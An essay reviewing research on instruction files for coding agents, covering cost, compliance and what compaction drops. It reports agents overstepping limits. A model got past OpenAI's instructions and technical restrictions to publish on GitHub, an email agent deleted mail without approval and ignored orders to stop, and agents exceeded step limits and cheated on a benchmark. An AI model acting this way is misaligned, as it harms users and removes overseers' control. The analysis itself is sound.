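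The file did seem to save time in one project. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with the page to consult. The average attempt took about 45 minutes without the file and 34 with it. These results come from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern while looking through the results afterwards. There was no such saving with Codex. It is still plausible that the warning helps, since an agent can't know how slow a test suite is until it has run it.

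### Do instruction files save money or cost money?

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a larger saving. They had Codex, with the model GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small code changes from 10 projects, each with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell from 99 seconds to 70, or by 28.64%, and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.58%.

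Gloaguen and colleagues instead found that generated files raised the average cost of a task, by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench. They report an increase of at most 19% for developers' files, but judging by their table of costs, 19% is the average. The increase for individual models ranged from about 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to about 42% for GPT-5.2.

The two teams measured different things, which explains part of the disagreement. Output makes up only about 2% of the tokens in a typical run of the kind Lulla and colleagues studied. The rest is input, which the model rereads at each step, and median input rose by 3.4% with the file. They didn't calculate the cost in dollars. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so the total cost may have fallen a little, but probably by much less than the run time.

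Khatri suggests that the choice of agent explains the rest, because one team tested Codex and the other Claude, and a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or hopeless for another. The point about borderline tasks is a good one. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them. But Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test only Claude. They also ran Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used, and that was the agent whose costs rose most. (Its costs also varied a great deal from task to task, so the 42% is a rough figure.)

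A better explanation may be that the cost depends on which instructions the file contains. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the instructions about testing from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on CtxBench and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, and its success rate didn't change significantly. Instructions to test thoroughly add to the agent's work, while a warning about a slow test suite reduces it. Lulla and colleagues selected files that covered conventions, project structure and the purpose of the project, and they suspect that this reduced the agent's exploring. That doesn't fit well with the finding that overviews don't speed up the search for the right code. Neither team has tested the two kinds of content against each other on the same tasks.

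Lulla and colleagues also didn't check whether the finished code was correct. They looked at 50 of the results and confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt, but their data can't show whether the faster runs produced equally good work.

### Does it matter what the file contains?

One experiment appears to show that almost any file helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it had solved in one or two of three trial attempts. It passed 50.0% of them with no rules, and 63.8% with either carefully chosen rules or rule files picked at random from GitHub. Rules for the wrong kind of programming and rules with their sentences shuffled also beat having no rules. The researchers think that any structured instructions make the model work more carefully.

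A simpler explanation is that the agent was unlucky in the run without rules. None of the seven kinds of rule file was significantly better than no file. The researchers point out that all seven came out ahead (p = 0.008), but this test assumes seven independent comparisons, and all seven used the same run without rules as their baseline. If that run came out low by chance, every kind of file would look helpful. In a second experiment, the researchers ran the same 58 tasks without rules three times and averaged 60.3%, slightly above the 59.6% average for the seven kinds of file in the first experiment.

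Zhang and colleagues also removed 18 selected rules one at a time. The three whose removal did the most harm were all prohibitions, and the four whose removal helped most were all positive instructions, such as "follow the existing code style". Removing a rule against refactoring unrelated code had the clearest effect, lowering the pass rate by 20 points on 35 tasks. Only this result was individually significant, and the researchers acknowledge that it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The effect is at least plausible, because an agent that leaves unrelated code alone has fewer opportunities to break something.

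The experiment also left out most of what people put into these files. Zhang and colleagues sorted 25,532 rules from GitHub and found that 64.9% were about a particular project, for example where it keeps a password. They tested only general rules, such as advice to write clear code, and a capable model probably follows most of those anyway. It is less able to supply facts about a particular project itself. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of instruction files, cites early research on agent skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) in which rules that named concrete commands or paths produced most of the gains. This fits the finding that agents started using uv when a file named it.

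Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents*, found that general rules can also make an agent do more work without solving more problems. They tested rules from a popular online collection on short, self-contained programming problems. With a simple agent on the BigCodeBench benchmark, the pass rate was 47% without rules and 45% with them, but the average solution grew from 36 lines to 69 and the agent used 64% more tokens.

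The same researchers then had a model generate many variants of a rule file, tested each on practice problems, and kept the ones that scored best. On the same benchmark, the resulting rules cut the average solution to 13 lines and reduced token use by 13% compared with no rules, without lowering the pass rate. The shorter code is unsurprising because the score rewarded it, and shorter code isn't always better, since an agent can shorten a program by leaving out comments and error handling. But Jiang and colleagues tested their generated rules before relying on them, unlike a team that runs a setup command and keeps the result untested. A real project would need its own practice tasks to test rules this way.

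### The tasks were already clear

The main limit of this evidence is that the experiments barely tested vague requests. A team might write an instruction file so that a short request is enough, but nearly all of these agents got much more than a short request.

Gloaguen and colleagues found that many of the original requests in their twelve projects were too vague to test, and some were blank. So they had another agent write a new description of each task, averaging 212 words, from the original discussion and the developers' finished code. For a new feature, the description had to specify the inputs, outputs, side effects and error handling, including the exact wording of any message shown to the user. Each description was supposed to avoid giving away the solution, and the researchers checked that it did.

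They had good reason to do this, because it would be unfair to fail an agent for missing a requirement it couldn't have known. But it also removed much of the ambiguity that an instruction file might have resolved. Suppose the sales export were a CtxBench task, and one line of the instruction file said the financial year starts in April. The finished code uses financial quarters, so the agent writing the new description would include the April start. The coding agent would then know about it with or without the file, and the file would appear to make no difference.

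The other experiments have a similar problem. Lulla and colleagues had a model write each task from the finished code, including acceptance criteria. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people had already screened. Khatri came closer to ordinary practice by giving the agent the developers' description of each change. But developers often write or revise these descriptions once they know what the change does, so the descriptions may answer questions that the original request left open.

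Gloaguen and colleagues also rewrote the SWE-bench tasks in the same way and tested two models on both versions, with and without a generated instruction file. Rewriting the tasks made a much bigger difference than any instruction file did.

| Model | Task description | No file | Generated file | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Original | 57.0% | 54.9% | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Rewritten | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
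| Qwen3-30B-Coder | Original | 30.3% | 32.4% | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | Rewritten | 46.9% | 44.9% | −2.0 |

Without an instruction file, the better description raised the success rate by 13.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 16.6 for Qwen3. This is good evidence for writing a detailed task specification, although the agent that wrote the better descriptions did so with hindsight.

The table also faintly suggests that files do better when the task is less clear. With both models, the generated file did better relative to no file on the original descriptions than on the rewritten ones, by two points for GPT-5.2 and four for Qwen3. Differences this small could easily be chance. The generated files are also the wrong kind for testing this, because the agent wrote them from what was already in the project. They can't contain decisions that exist only in someone's head, and a file written by people ought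 to help most by supplying those decisions.

### What hidden tests don't measure

Some instructions have little to do with whether the code works. A team may want every agent to install packages with uv, even though the program would run just as well with another installer. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents switched to uv as instructed, but the success rate did not measure whether they followed that instruction.

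*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which an agent added a component that sends requests to an internal server but left it off the list of components allowed to do so. The security policy would have rejected those requests when the software ran. A test that replaces the internal server with a stand-in could easily pass while the real system failed. A reviewer noticed the omission, and the team added a rule about it to its instruction file.

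Researchers can measure such things with separate checks. *SWE-NFI* (2026) has 188 tasks based on real code changes. It combines tests that the program still works with 92 automatic rules about documentation, error handling, the choice of libraries, coding style and program logic. *Harness-IF* (2026) covers rules about the way an agent works, such as how to name a branch, and judges each from the record of what the agent did. Adding checks like these to CtxBench would show whether the developers' files achieve what the developers wanted. The checks should cover the whole run, since agents tend to follow such rules less as they write more code, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026).

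*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on code quality from real projects. It studied open-source projects before and after they began using coding agents, and compared them with similar projects that hadn't. The main analysis covers projects that had not previously used an AI tool in the code editor. In projects with no instruction file or other shared AI settings, code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 53%, and warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 24%. In projects that had either, the increases were 27% and 14%.

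These figures don't show that the files kept the code simpler. Projects with AI settings had far more followers on GitHub, and their teams may have reviewed code more carefully. Some teams may have added the files only after they started using agents. Chance could also explain the gap between the two complexity estimates, which is only about 1.3 times its standard error if we treat the estimates as independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis, which seems right.

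They also examined 441 private repositories from 27 companies, but only to see how teams adopt AI settings. Teams had never changed 73.8% of the files after adding them. Whether the files helped agents in those companies is still unknown. The experiments by Gloaguen, Khatri and Zhang all used public Python projects. Models have seen a great deal of public Python in training, and Gloaguen and colleagues point out that this training may already cover the usual tools. A good file might help more when an agent works on private code, such as a company's own billing system, or in a less common language.

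### How to measure the ambiguity a file removes

A study of whether instruction files make vague requests workable would need to include vague requests. The projects in CtxBench would be a good starting point because they have both instruction files written by developers and original requests that the researchers found too vague. Each agent would attempt each task four times, using the vague request and the detailed description, each with and without the developers' file.

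The share of the ambiguity that the file removes would then be

R = (V₁ − V₀) / (D₀ − V₀)

V₀ and V₁ are the success rates on vague requests without and with the file, and D₀ is the success rate on detailed descriptions without it. Suppose agents pass 70% of the tasks with a detailed description, 40% with a vague request, and 55% with a vague request and the file. The file recovers 15 of the 30 points lost to vagueness, so R is 0.5. If the file also raised success on the detailed tasks by 5 points, some of its benefit is probably unrelated to ambiguity, and the researchers should subtract those 5 points from the 15, which would lower R to a third.

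If researchers made requests vague by removing details, the result could range from a large benefit to none, depending on whether the file contains those details. It would be better to use requests as people wrote them and sort each missing detail by where the answer is. The file should help with details it contains, perhaps save some searching for those recorded elsewhere in the project, and do nothing for decisions that nobody has written down.

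A fifth condition, with a vague request and an instruction file from an unrelated project, would show whether any file at all makes the agent more careful, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. Letting the agent ask questions in some runs would show whether a file reduces the number it needs to ask. Khatri's calculation suggests that researchers would need at least 120 tasks to detect a difference of 10 points. CtxBench has 138 tasks, but many may reveal no difference because they are too easy or too hard for the particular agent being tested.

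## Whether agents keep to the briefing they are given

An instruction file can contain the right answer and still not help, because the agent has to act on it at the right moment, perhaps hours after the harness loaded the file. By then the agent may have too many instructions to follow, or two that contradict each other, and context compaction may have removed the one it needs. The instruction may also be out of date, or it may be unclear whether it applies.

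### How many instructions can a model follow at once?

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested a very simple kind of instruction. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list, and varied the list from 10 words to 500. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 made almost no mistakes up to 150 words or more and then declined. Other models got steadily worse from the start, and the weakest dropped sharply while the lists were still short. Models were most likely to favour words near the top when the list had 150 to 200 words. As the lists grew, their errors were mostly missing words rather than variants of the required ones.

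The advice that models can't follow more than 150 to 200 instructions comes from this test, but the models tested date from early 2025. A company blog post by Arize, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, describes a 2026 repeat of the test and claims the improvement in its title. *Prompt Design at Scale*, a July 2026 paper, still says that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, and calls this finding robust and well replicated. The limit probably still exists but is much higher for newer models.

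Most briefings contain far fewer instructions than that. In *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark drawn from industrial applications and open-source agents, the average instruction has 14 constraints. But such constraints can be much harder to follow than a list of words. For example, an agent told to "run the slow tests only once, at the end" has to remember this when it reaches the end.

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of instruction in three coding harnesses. The rules in its 217 tasks came from the system prompt, the user's request, project files, tool descriptions and reminders that the harness inserts during the session. Language models judged the record of each run against a checklist averaging about 33 items per task. The eight models tested passed 80% to 86% of the individual checks, but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of the tasks.

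Some gap between those figures is to be expected. An agent with an independent 86% chance of passing each of 33 checks would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. The actual rate was higher, so the violations must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. Still, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight, broke at least one rule in nearly three quarters of its tasks. How serious a violation is depends on the rule. Most models also complied less in longer sessions, although Claude Opus 4.5 did not.

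### One simple rule, many times over

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* measured compliance with a rule that is hard to misunderstand. The instruction file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `@tracked`. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, the study varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, changed the rule's position in it, and spread the surrounding instructions over several files. In some sessions, a second file contradicted the rule by banning comments inside functions.

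None of these changes had a detectable effect. The evidence of no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and splitting.

Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code, with each additional function lowering the odds by about 5.6%. If an agent included the comment in its first function 90% of the time and the odds fell steadily at that rate, it would include the comment about 84% of the time ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven and depended on the task, and much of it came within the first three or four functions. The study was not designed to test for this decline, but the same trend appeared in a second project and with Opus 4.6.

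Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, used almost the same rule to test whether wording matters. For 86 CtxBench tasks, they added one line to the end of the project's instruction file, in one of four versions. The plain version told the agent to add the comment to every Python function it added or changed. Another explained that an audit system uses the comment to find code written by agents. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibition began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment". A session counted as compliant only if every function had the comment.

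| Harness and model | Plain | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

All four versions require the same thing, but the wording made a significant difference for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next. For the other three models, the conditional version did worse than both the plain version and the version with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents can overlook a conditional rule more easily because they first have to judge whether the condition applies.

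They tested only one sentence of each kind, so the results may be due to the particular sentence rather than its kind. This is a particular concern with the prohibition, which is an order to do something, phrased as a ban. Its poor results therefore don't contradict the tentative finding by Zhang and colleagues that real prohibitions, such as a ban on changing unrelated code, are useful.

The differences between rows are larger than most of the differences between columns. If members of a team use different agents with the same AGENTS.md file, a rule may work well in one agent and hardly at all in another. Tsuchida and colleagues ran the models in the last two rows only in qwen-code, so they can't tell whether the low rates there come from the models or from the harness.

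### Which instruction wins

Ding and colleagues also built 32 tasks that each contained one deliberate contradiction. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, including its instruction files, the models followed the request in 67% to 96% of cases. When the system prompt contradicted the documentation, they followed the system prompt in 61% to 94%. When the request contradicted the system prompt, they followed the request in 40% to 64%. These percentages are rough because the 32 tasks are split among the three kinds of conflict.

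According to the AGENTS.md website, the user's request overrides every file, and in practice it usually did. A request can therefore override a rule in an instruction file even if the person making it has never read the file. If the file bans customer names from exports and the sales manager asks for "everything we have on each order", the agent will probably include the names.

An agent can also come across instructions in the material it is working on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and published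 its method in the public repository, despite OpenAI's restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several used it in their own entries.

OpenAI treats this mainly as a problem of persistence, because earlier models met the same restrictions and gave up on the GitHub step. But if those models gave up only because they couldn't reach GitHub, they had also put the contest's instructions ahead of OpenAI's. In that case, earlier models may have been choosing the wrong instructions too, and this went unnoticed until a model was able to carry them out.

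OpenAI also reports that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember improved their behavior on those runs. It gives no figures for either finding.

### The inbox and the lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to look through her email. The agent ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people connect to their own accounts. According to her posts, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent removed hundreds of emails without her approval. It carried on when she told it to stop, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

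Yue blamed compaction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent, she said, "lost my original instruction". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the instruction existed only in the chat. OpenClaw also has a memory file that survives compaction, and the agent added the rule to it afterwards.

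This explanation is plausible, but nobody has published logs that would confirm it. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the rule. The agent's failure to obey her orders to stop is harder to explain, since those were new messages. Another possible cause is a conflict with other instructions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

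In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user asked it to suggest deletions but wait for approval before acting. Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

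The summary had kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions in which the rule was missing (37%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. This is good evidence that losing a rule can cause this kind of accident, but the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the context window.

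### Which instructions compaction loses

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted rules like Yue's into long conversations and found that on average only 17% survived compaction. That average includes two simple methods that kept almost nothing and don't use a language model to write a summary. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the test. The researchers built each long conversation by joining an average of 128 separate ones, which may have made a rule from the first one seem to no longer apply, even though it said it applied for the rest of the session.

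Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found smaller losses in real use. In 44 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of real conversations with coding agents, they identified 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them according to one judging model and about 75% according to another.

Summaries dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues think that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. If a summary for the sales export omits the CSV format, the agent can still find it in the half-finished code, but it can't recover an omitted instruction like "don't touch the invoice module" from the code.

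The same researchers studied repeated compaction on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a program without seeing its source code. The first message contains three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access, and no wrapping of the original program. The prompt for writing summaries includes an instruction to list constraints that should persist. Even so, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Some of the increase probably comes from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted often and also dropped more rules. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

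Success rates don't reveal this kind of loss. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the researchers made compaction more frequent, because the agents could reread their own files and carry on. The results also don't show that losing the rules led agents to cheat, since the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

### Rules that tell an agent to stop

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects' rules for contributions made with AI. Agents sometimes followed rules that added a step. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, for instance, disclosed the use of AI in 37% of runs and carried out the required verification in 42%. But without further prompting from the researchers, no agent ever followed a rule that required it to do less than the task asked, either by not contributing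 at all or by leaving a step to a human.

One reason is that the agents rarely knew the rules, as they opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But according to Tsuchida and colleagues, who summarise the same study, agents still didn't refuse when the prompt included the exact text of the rule. The result for leaving a step to a human is more tentative because it rests on nine or ten valid runs per agent.

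This is discouraging for anyone who writes "ask me before you change the database" in an instruction file, because that rule also requires the agent to stop before it has finished. However, the agents in this study were dealing with a policy that a project wrote for outsiders, and they might take their own user's instructions more seriously.

### Rules that are out of date or unclear

An agent can also do damage by following its briefing. Suppose the instruction file says to save generated files in a storage area that the company has since opened to its suppliers. An agent that obeys will put the quarterly sales figures where suppliers can read them. Compliance experiments can't detect this because the researchers plant a rule that is correct for the test. As agents become more obedient, outdated lines will do more harm. Nobody knows how common such lines are, but most of the company files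 in the study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had never changed.

Other rules are up to date but hard to apply. An agent given the rule "Don't export personal data without approval" can't tell from it whether a customer number is personal data, or whose approval it needs. This may have happened in the inbox experiment. After compaction, the scripted user told the agent to continue. An agent that had just suggested a list of deletions could take "continue" as permission to carry them out, which may explain some of the deletions made even when the rule was restated.

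### Do shorter files help?

In the `@tracked` experiment, the agent followed the rule about as well in a file of 500 lines as in one of 25. This gives little support to the idea that keeping instruction files short, as is usually advised, makes agents more obedient. The experiment tested only one rule, though, and an agent has more to break in a file with a hundred rules than in a file with ten. Short files are also easier to keep up to date, which may be the better reason for keeping them short.

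Another option is to load a rule only when it becomes relevant, as Claude Code does with instruction files in subfolders. This should help with rules that the agent would otherwise have read hours earlier, but the evidence is mixed. In *OctoBench*, models did well on reminders that the harness inserted during the session and worse on rules in agent skills. Claude Opus 4.5 followed all the skill rules in 58% of tasks, and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12%. The skill rules may be harder to follow. The contribution study also suggests that an agent may never open a file it has to fetch itself, so it's safer for the harness to load the rule.

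The harness can also protect rules from compaction. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that uses a model to collect the user's rules in a separate list, then adds the list to the summary after each compaction. More than 90% of the rules survived. When asked to choose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it, the model chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time. Claude Code similarly protects rules in the project's main CLAUDE.md by reloading that file.

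### Rules enforced by software

Software can check an agent's actions afterwards or block them in advance. Ding and colleagues tried checking, the milder approach, with four models, telling each one which checks it had failed and having it try again. On tasks in which the models had failed only some of the checks, the share in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed every rule rose from 38% to 46%, and ChatGLM-4.6 improved most, from 21% to 38%. All four models still broke a rule in more than half of these tasks after the feedback.

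*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared limits enforced by software with limits written in prompts. In both setups, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. One setup used CodeScribe, which capped the number of steps, limited context and protected certain files. The other used Claude Code with unrestricted access and stated its rules only in prompts. The Claude Code agents often exceeded their limit of 30 steps, reaching 67 in one case, while the CodeScribe agents never exceeded theirs.

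Agents stayed within the limit when the software enforced it, as expected. The more useful result is how far they went when only a prompt set the limit. The comparison covers just a few runs, and the two arrangements also differed in other ways.

Yue's agent only had to read emails and suggest what to delete. If it had lacked permission to delete anything, her emails would have been safe even when it lost her instruction. Permissions are the obvious remedy when a program can detect the forbidden action. A program can also check that every function has its comment. But it can't easily determine whether a change is "unrelated" to the task or whether an export contains more than the accountants need, so those rules have to stay in the written instructions.

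Software limits can fail as well. In the NanoGPT case, OpenAI had a written instruction and a technical restriction, and the model got past both. OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue.

### Would a question have helped?

In the NanoGPT case, the model had two instructions about where to publish, and asking someone at OpenAI which to follow would have been enough to settle it. OpenAI's instruction was clear, so the model shouldn't have needed to ask, but asking would have been far better than following the wrong one. A question would also be enough when a request contradicts an instruction file or a rule doesn't clearly cover the case, as long as the agent notices the problem. An outdated rule is harder to catch this way, because the agent has no reason to doubt the file if the old storage area still exists.

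In the inbox case, Yue had told the agent to check with her before acting, but it didn't, possibly because compaction had removed her instruction. An agent can lose or ignore an instruction to ask permission, just as it can any other written instruction. A permission request from the harness doesn't depend on the agent's memory, because the software raises it every time the agent tries to delete something.

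Asking a question would not have prevented the missing `@tracked` comments, because the rule was clear and the agent left them out anyway. In a few runs in that study, Opus 4.7 replied with a clarifying question instead of code, although the researcher had run it in a mode where nobody could answer. The study excluded those runs from the compliance rate because there was no code to score.

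## How much context real users give, and how much benchmarks give

In the `@tracked` study, nobody could answer the questions Opus 4.7 asked. Most benchmarks for coding agents also have the agent work alone, with a task description and a copy of the project, and require it to pass hidden tests. One could argue that benchmark scores are too high, because the descriptions are much fuller than anything a real user would type. One could also argue that they are too low, because an agent in everyday use also has instruction files, earlier work to build on and a user who corrects its mistakes.

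Both complaints can be true of the same task. If someone turned the sales export into a benchmark task, the description would probably run to a few hundred words and state the file format, which roles may download the file and how to treat refunds. The real sales manager typed six words, but the manager's agent may also have an instruction file that explains the financial year, and the manager will look at the first version and object if the refunds are wrong.

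### How often agents ask in real sessions

Liu and colleagues drew their 100 sessions from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection that now holds almost 18,000. The sessions come from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had installed a logging tool made by the company Entire. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the main figures on questions and interruptions come from those sessions alone.

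Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in reply. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected the work or reported that something was broken.

The collection averages about 13 user prompts per session, so at these rates an agent would ask a question once every two or three sessions, and the user would push back about six times per session. Agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted an explanation or tests. Many other prompts are routine requests, such as saving changes to the project's history, which give an agent little to ask about.

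The 46% includes users who changed their minds and users who reported ordinary bugs, so it doesn't measure bad briefing. A small language model assigned the labels. When Baumann and colleagues checked it on 100 prompts, it agreed with people 79% of the time about whether the user was pushing back. It was also instructed to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases if the prompt contained words like "wrong" or "broken".

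Missing information did not cause all of the trouble. One user asked the agent to update a README file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and resent the request word for word.

### Why Anthropic found more questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, while SWE-chat shows the opposite. Both studies cover Claude Code, but they differ in several ways.

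| | Baumann and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions | All interactive users of Claude Code |
| Period | January to September 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Median length of a turn | About 20 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Turns that users interrupted | 3.5% to 5.2% | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones |
| More common | Interruptions | Questions from the agent |

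Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising and don't explain it. One likely cause is that the two teams counted different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarifying question is a call to Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool. The collection contains 8,601 such calls, or about 3.8 for every 100 user prompts, which is close to the reported rate. If the researchers counted only these calls, they missed the questions the agent typed at the end of its replies. Anthropic used Claude to classify what happened in each session, which could catch typed questions too.

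The shorter turns in SWE-chat may also reduce how often agents ask questions, since an agent that works for 20 seconds has less time to run into a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If the developers in SWE-chat tend to break their work into small steps, their agents would have less reason to ask.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In 21% it stopped to get diagnostic information or test results, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, in 12% to get a password or other access it lacked, and in 11% to get approval before acting.

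Stops over vague requests and missing access together make up a quarter of the total. A better briefing could have prevented most of the stops over vague requests, and someone could have arranged the access in advance. A briefing might also have settled some of the choices between approaches, if the person already had a preference, but it could hardly have supplied the results of tests that nobody had run yet. These figures come from the company that makes the product, and its own model sorted the stops, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

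Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code suggest that agents sometimes fail to ask when they should. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or correct Claude. Only 5% were to change the requirements. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Users also tend to step in just before the coding begins. In SWE-chat, agents' calls to leave plan mode make up 0.1% of all tool calls, but such a call was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Some users evidently read the plan and stop the agent while mistakes are still easy to correct.

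### What people leave out of their first request

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 first requests from an earlier release of SWE-chat with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A language model sorted the contents of each into categories. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the bug or the desired feature and added at most a minor detail, such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse.

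| Type of request | Information | Real requests | Benchmark descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | What the software should do instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix | Steps that reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix | Software versions and other details of the environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New feature | Why the user wants it | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The difference in length is smaller. Real requests averaged 1,427 characters, about 85% of the lowest average among four benchmarks, whose descriptions averaged from 1,672 to 2,776 characters. A few users who paste in long error messages can raise an average a lot, so the typical request may be much shorter.

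A short request can also be complete. One task in the new benchmark reads, in full, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." It doesn't explain why the option is needed, but a developer who knows the project would largely know what to build. This may be why Liu and colleagues judged nearly half of their first instructions complete, even though few real requests contain more than the problem itself.

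Other requests are short because they cover only the first step. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a SWE-chat session in which a developer is reorganising a database. The developer asks for one table, then another, then a third, and only later explains how the tables should refer to each other. The first message describes the first table well enough, though not the whole project. Kim and colleagues kept only the first message of each session, so their figures don't include anything that users added later.

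The comparison of lengths also excludes AGENTS.md files and other documents that users rely on to brief agents, so a six-word request counts as six words even if the harness has already loaded several pages of instructions.

More importantly, they removed 523 first prompts that were plans written by Claude Code in plan mode, a third of the 1,589 coding and debugging requests they started with. This was reasonable, because they wanted to know how people write and an agent had written these plans. But a coding agent that starts from a reviewed plan has a detailed briefing, whoever wrote it. If we add the 523 plans back and assume they all contained more than a bare problem statement, the share of sparse requests falls from 88% to about 51%.

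Users type much less than benchmark designers do, but that doesn't mean nine out of ten agents start work with only a sentence or two of context.

### What the missing details cost

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of sparse requests by producing several versions of each of 381 tasks from the two benchmarks. A language model divided the original description into categories of information and rewrote it in the casual style of real users. The researchers could then leave out one category at a time while keeping the same project and hidden tests. Seven models attempted each task three times in a simple harness, with no user to answer questions.

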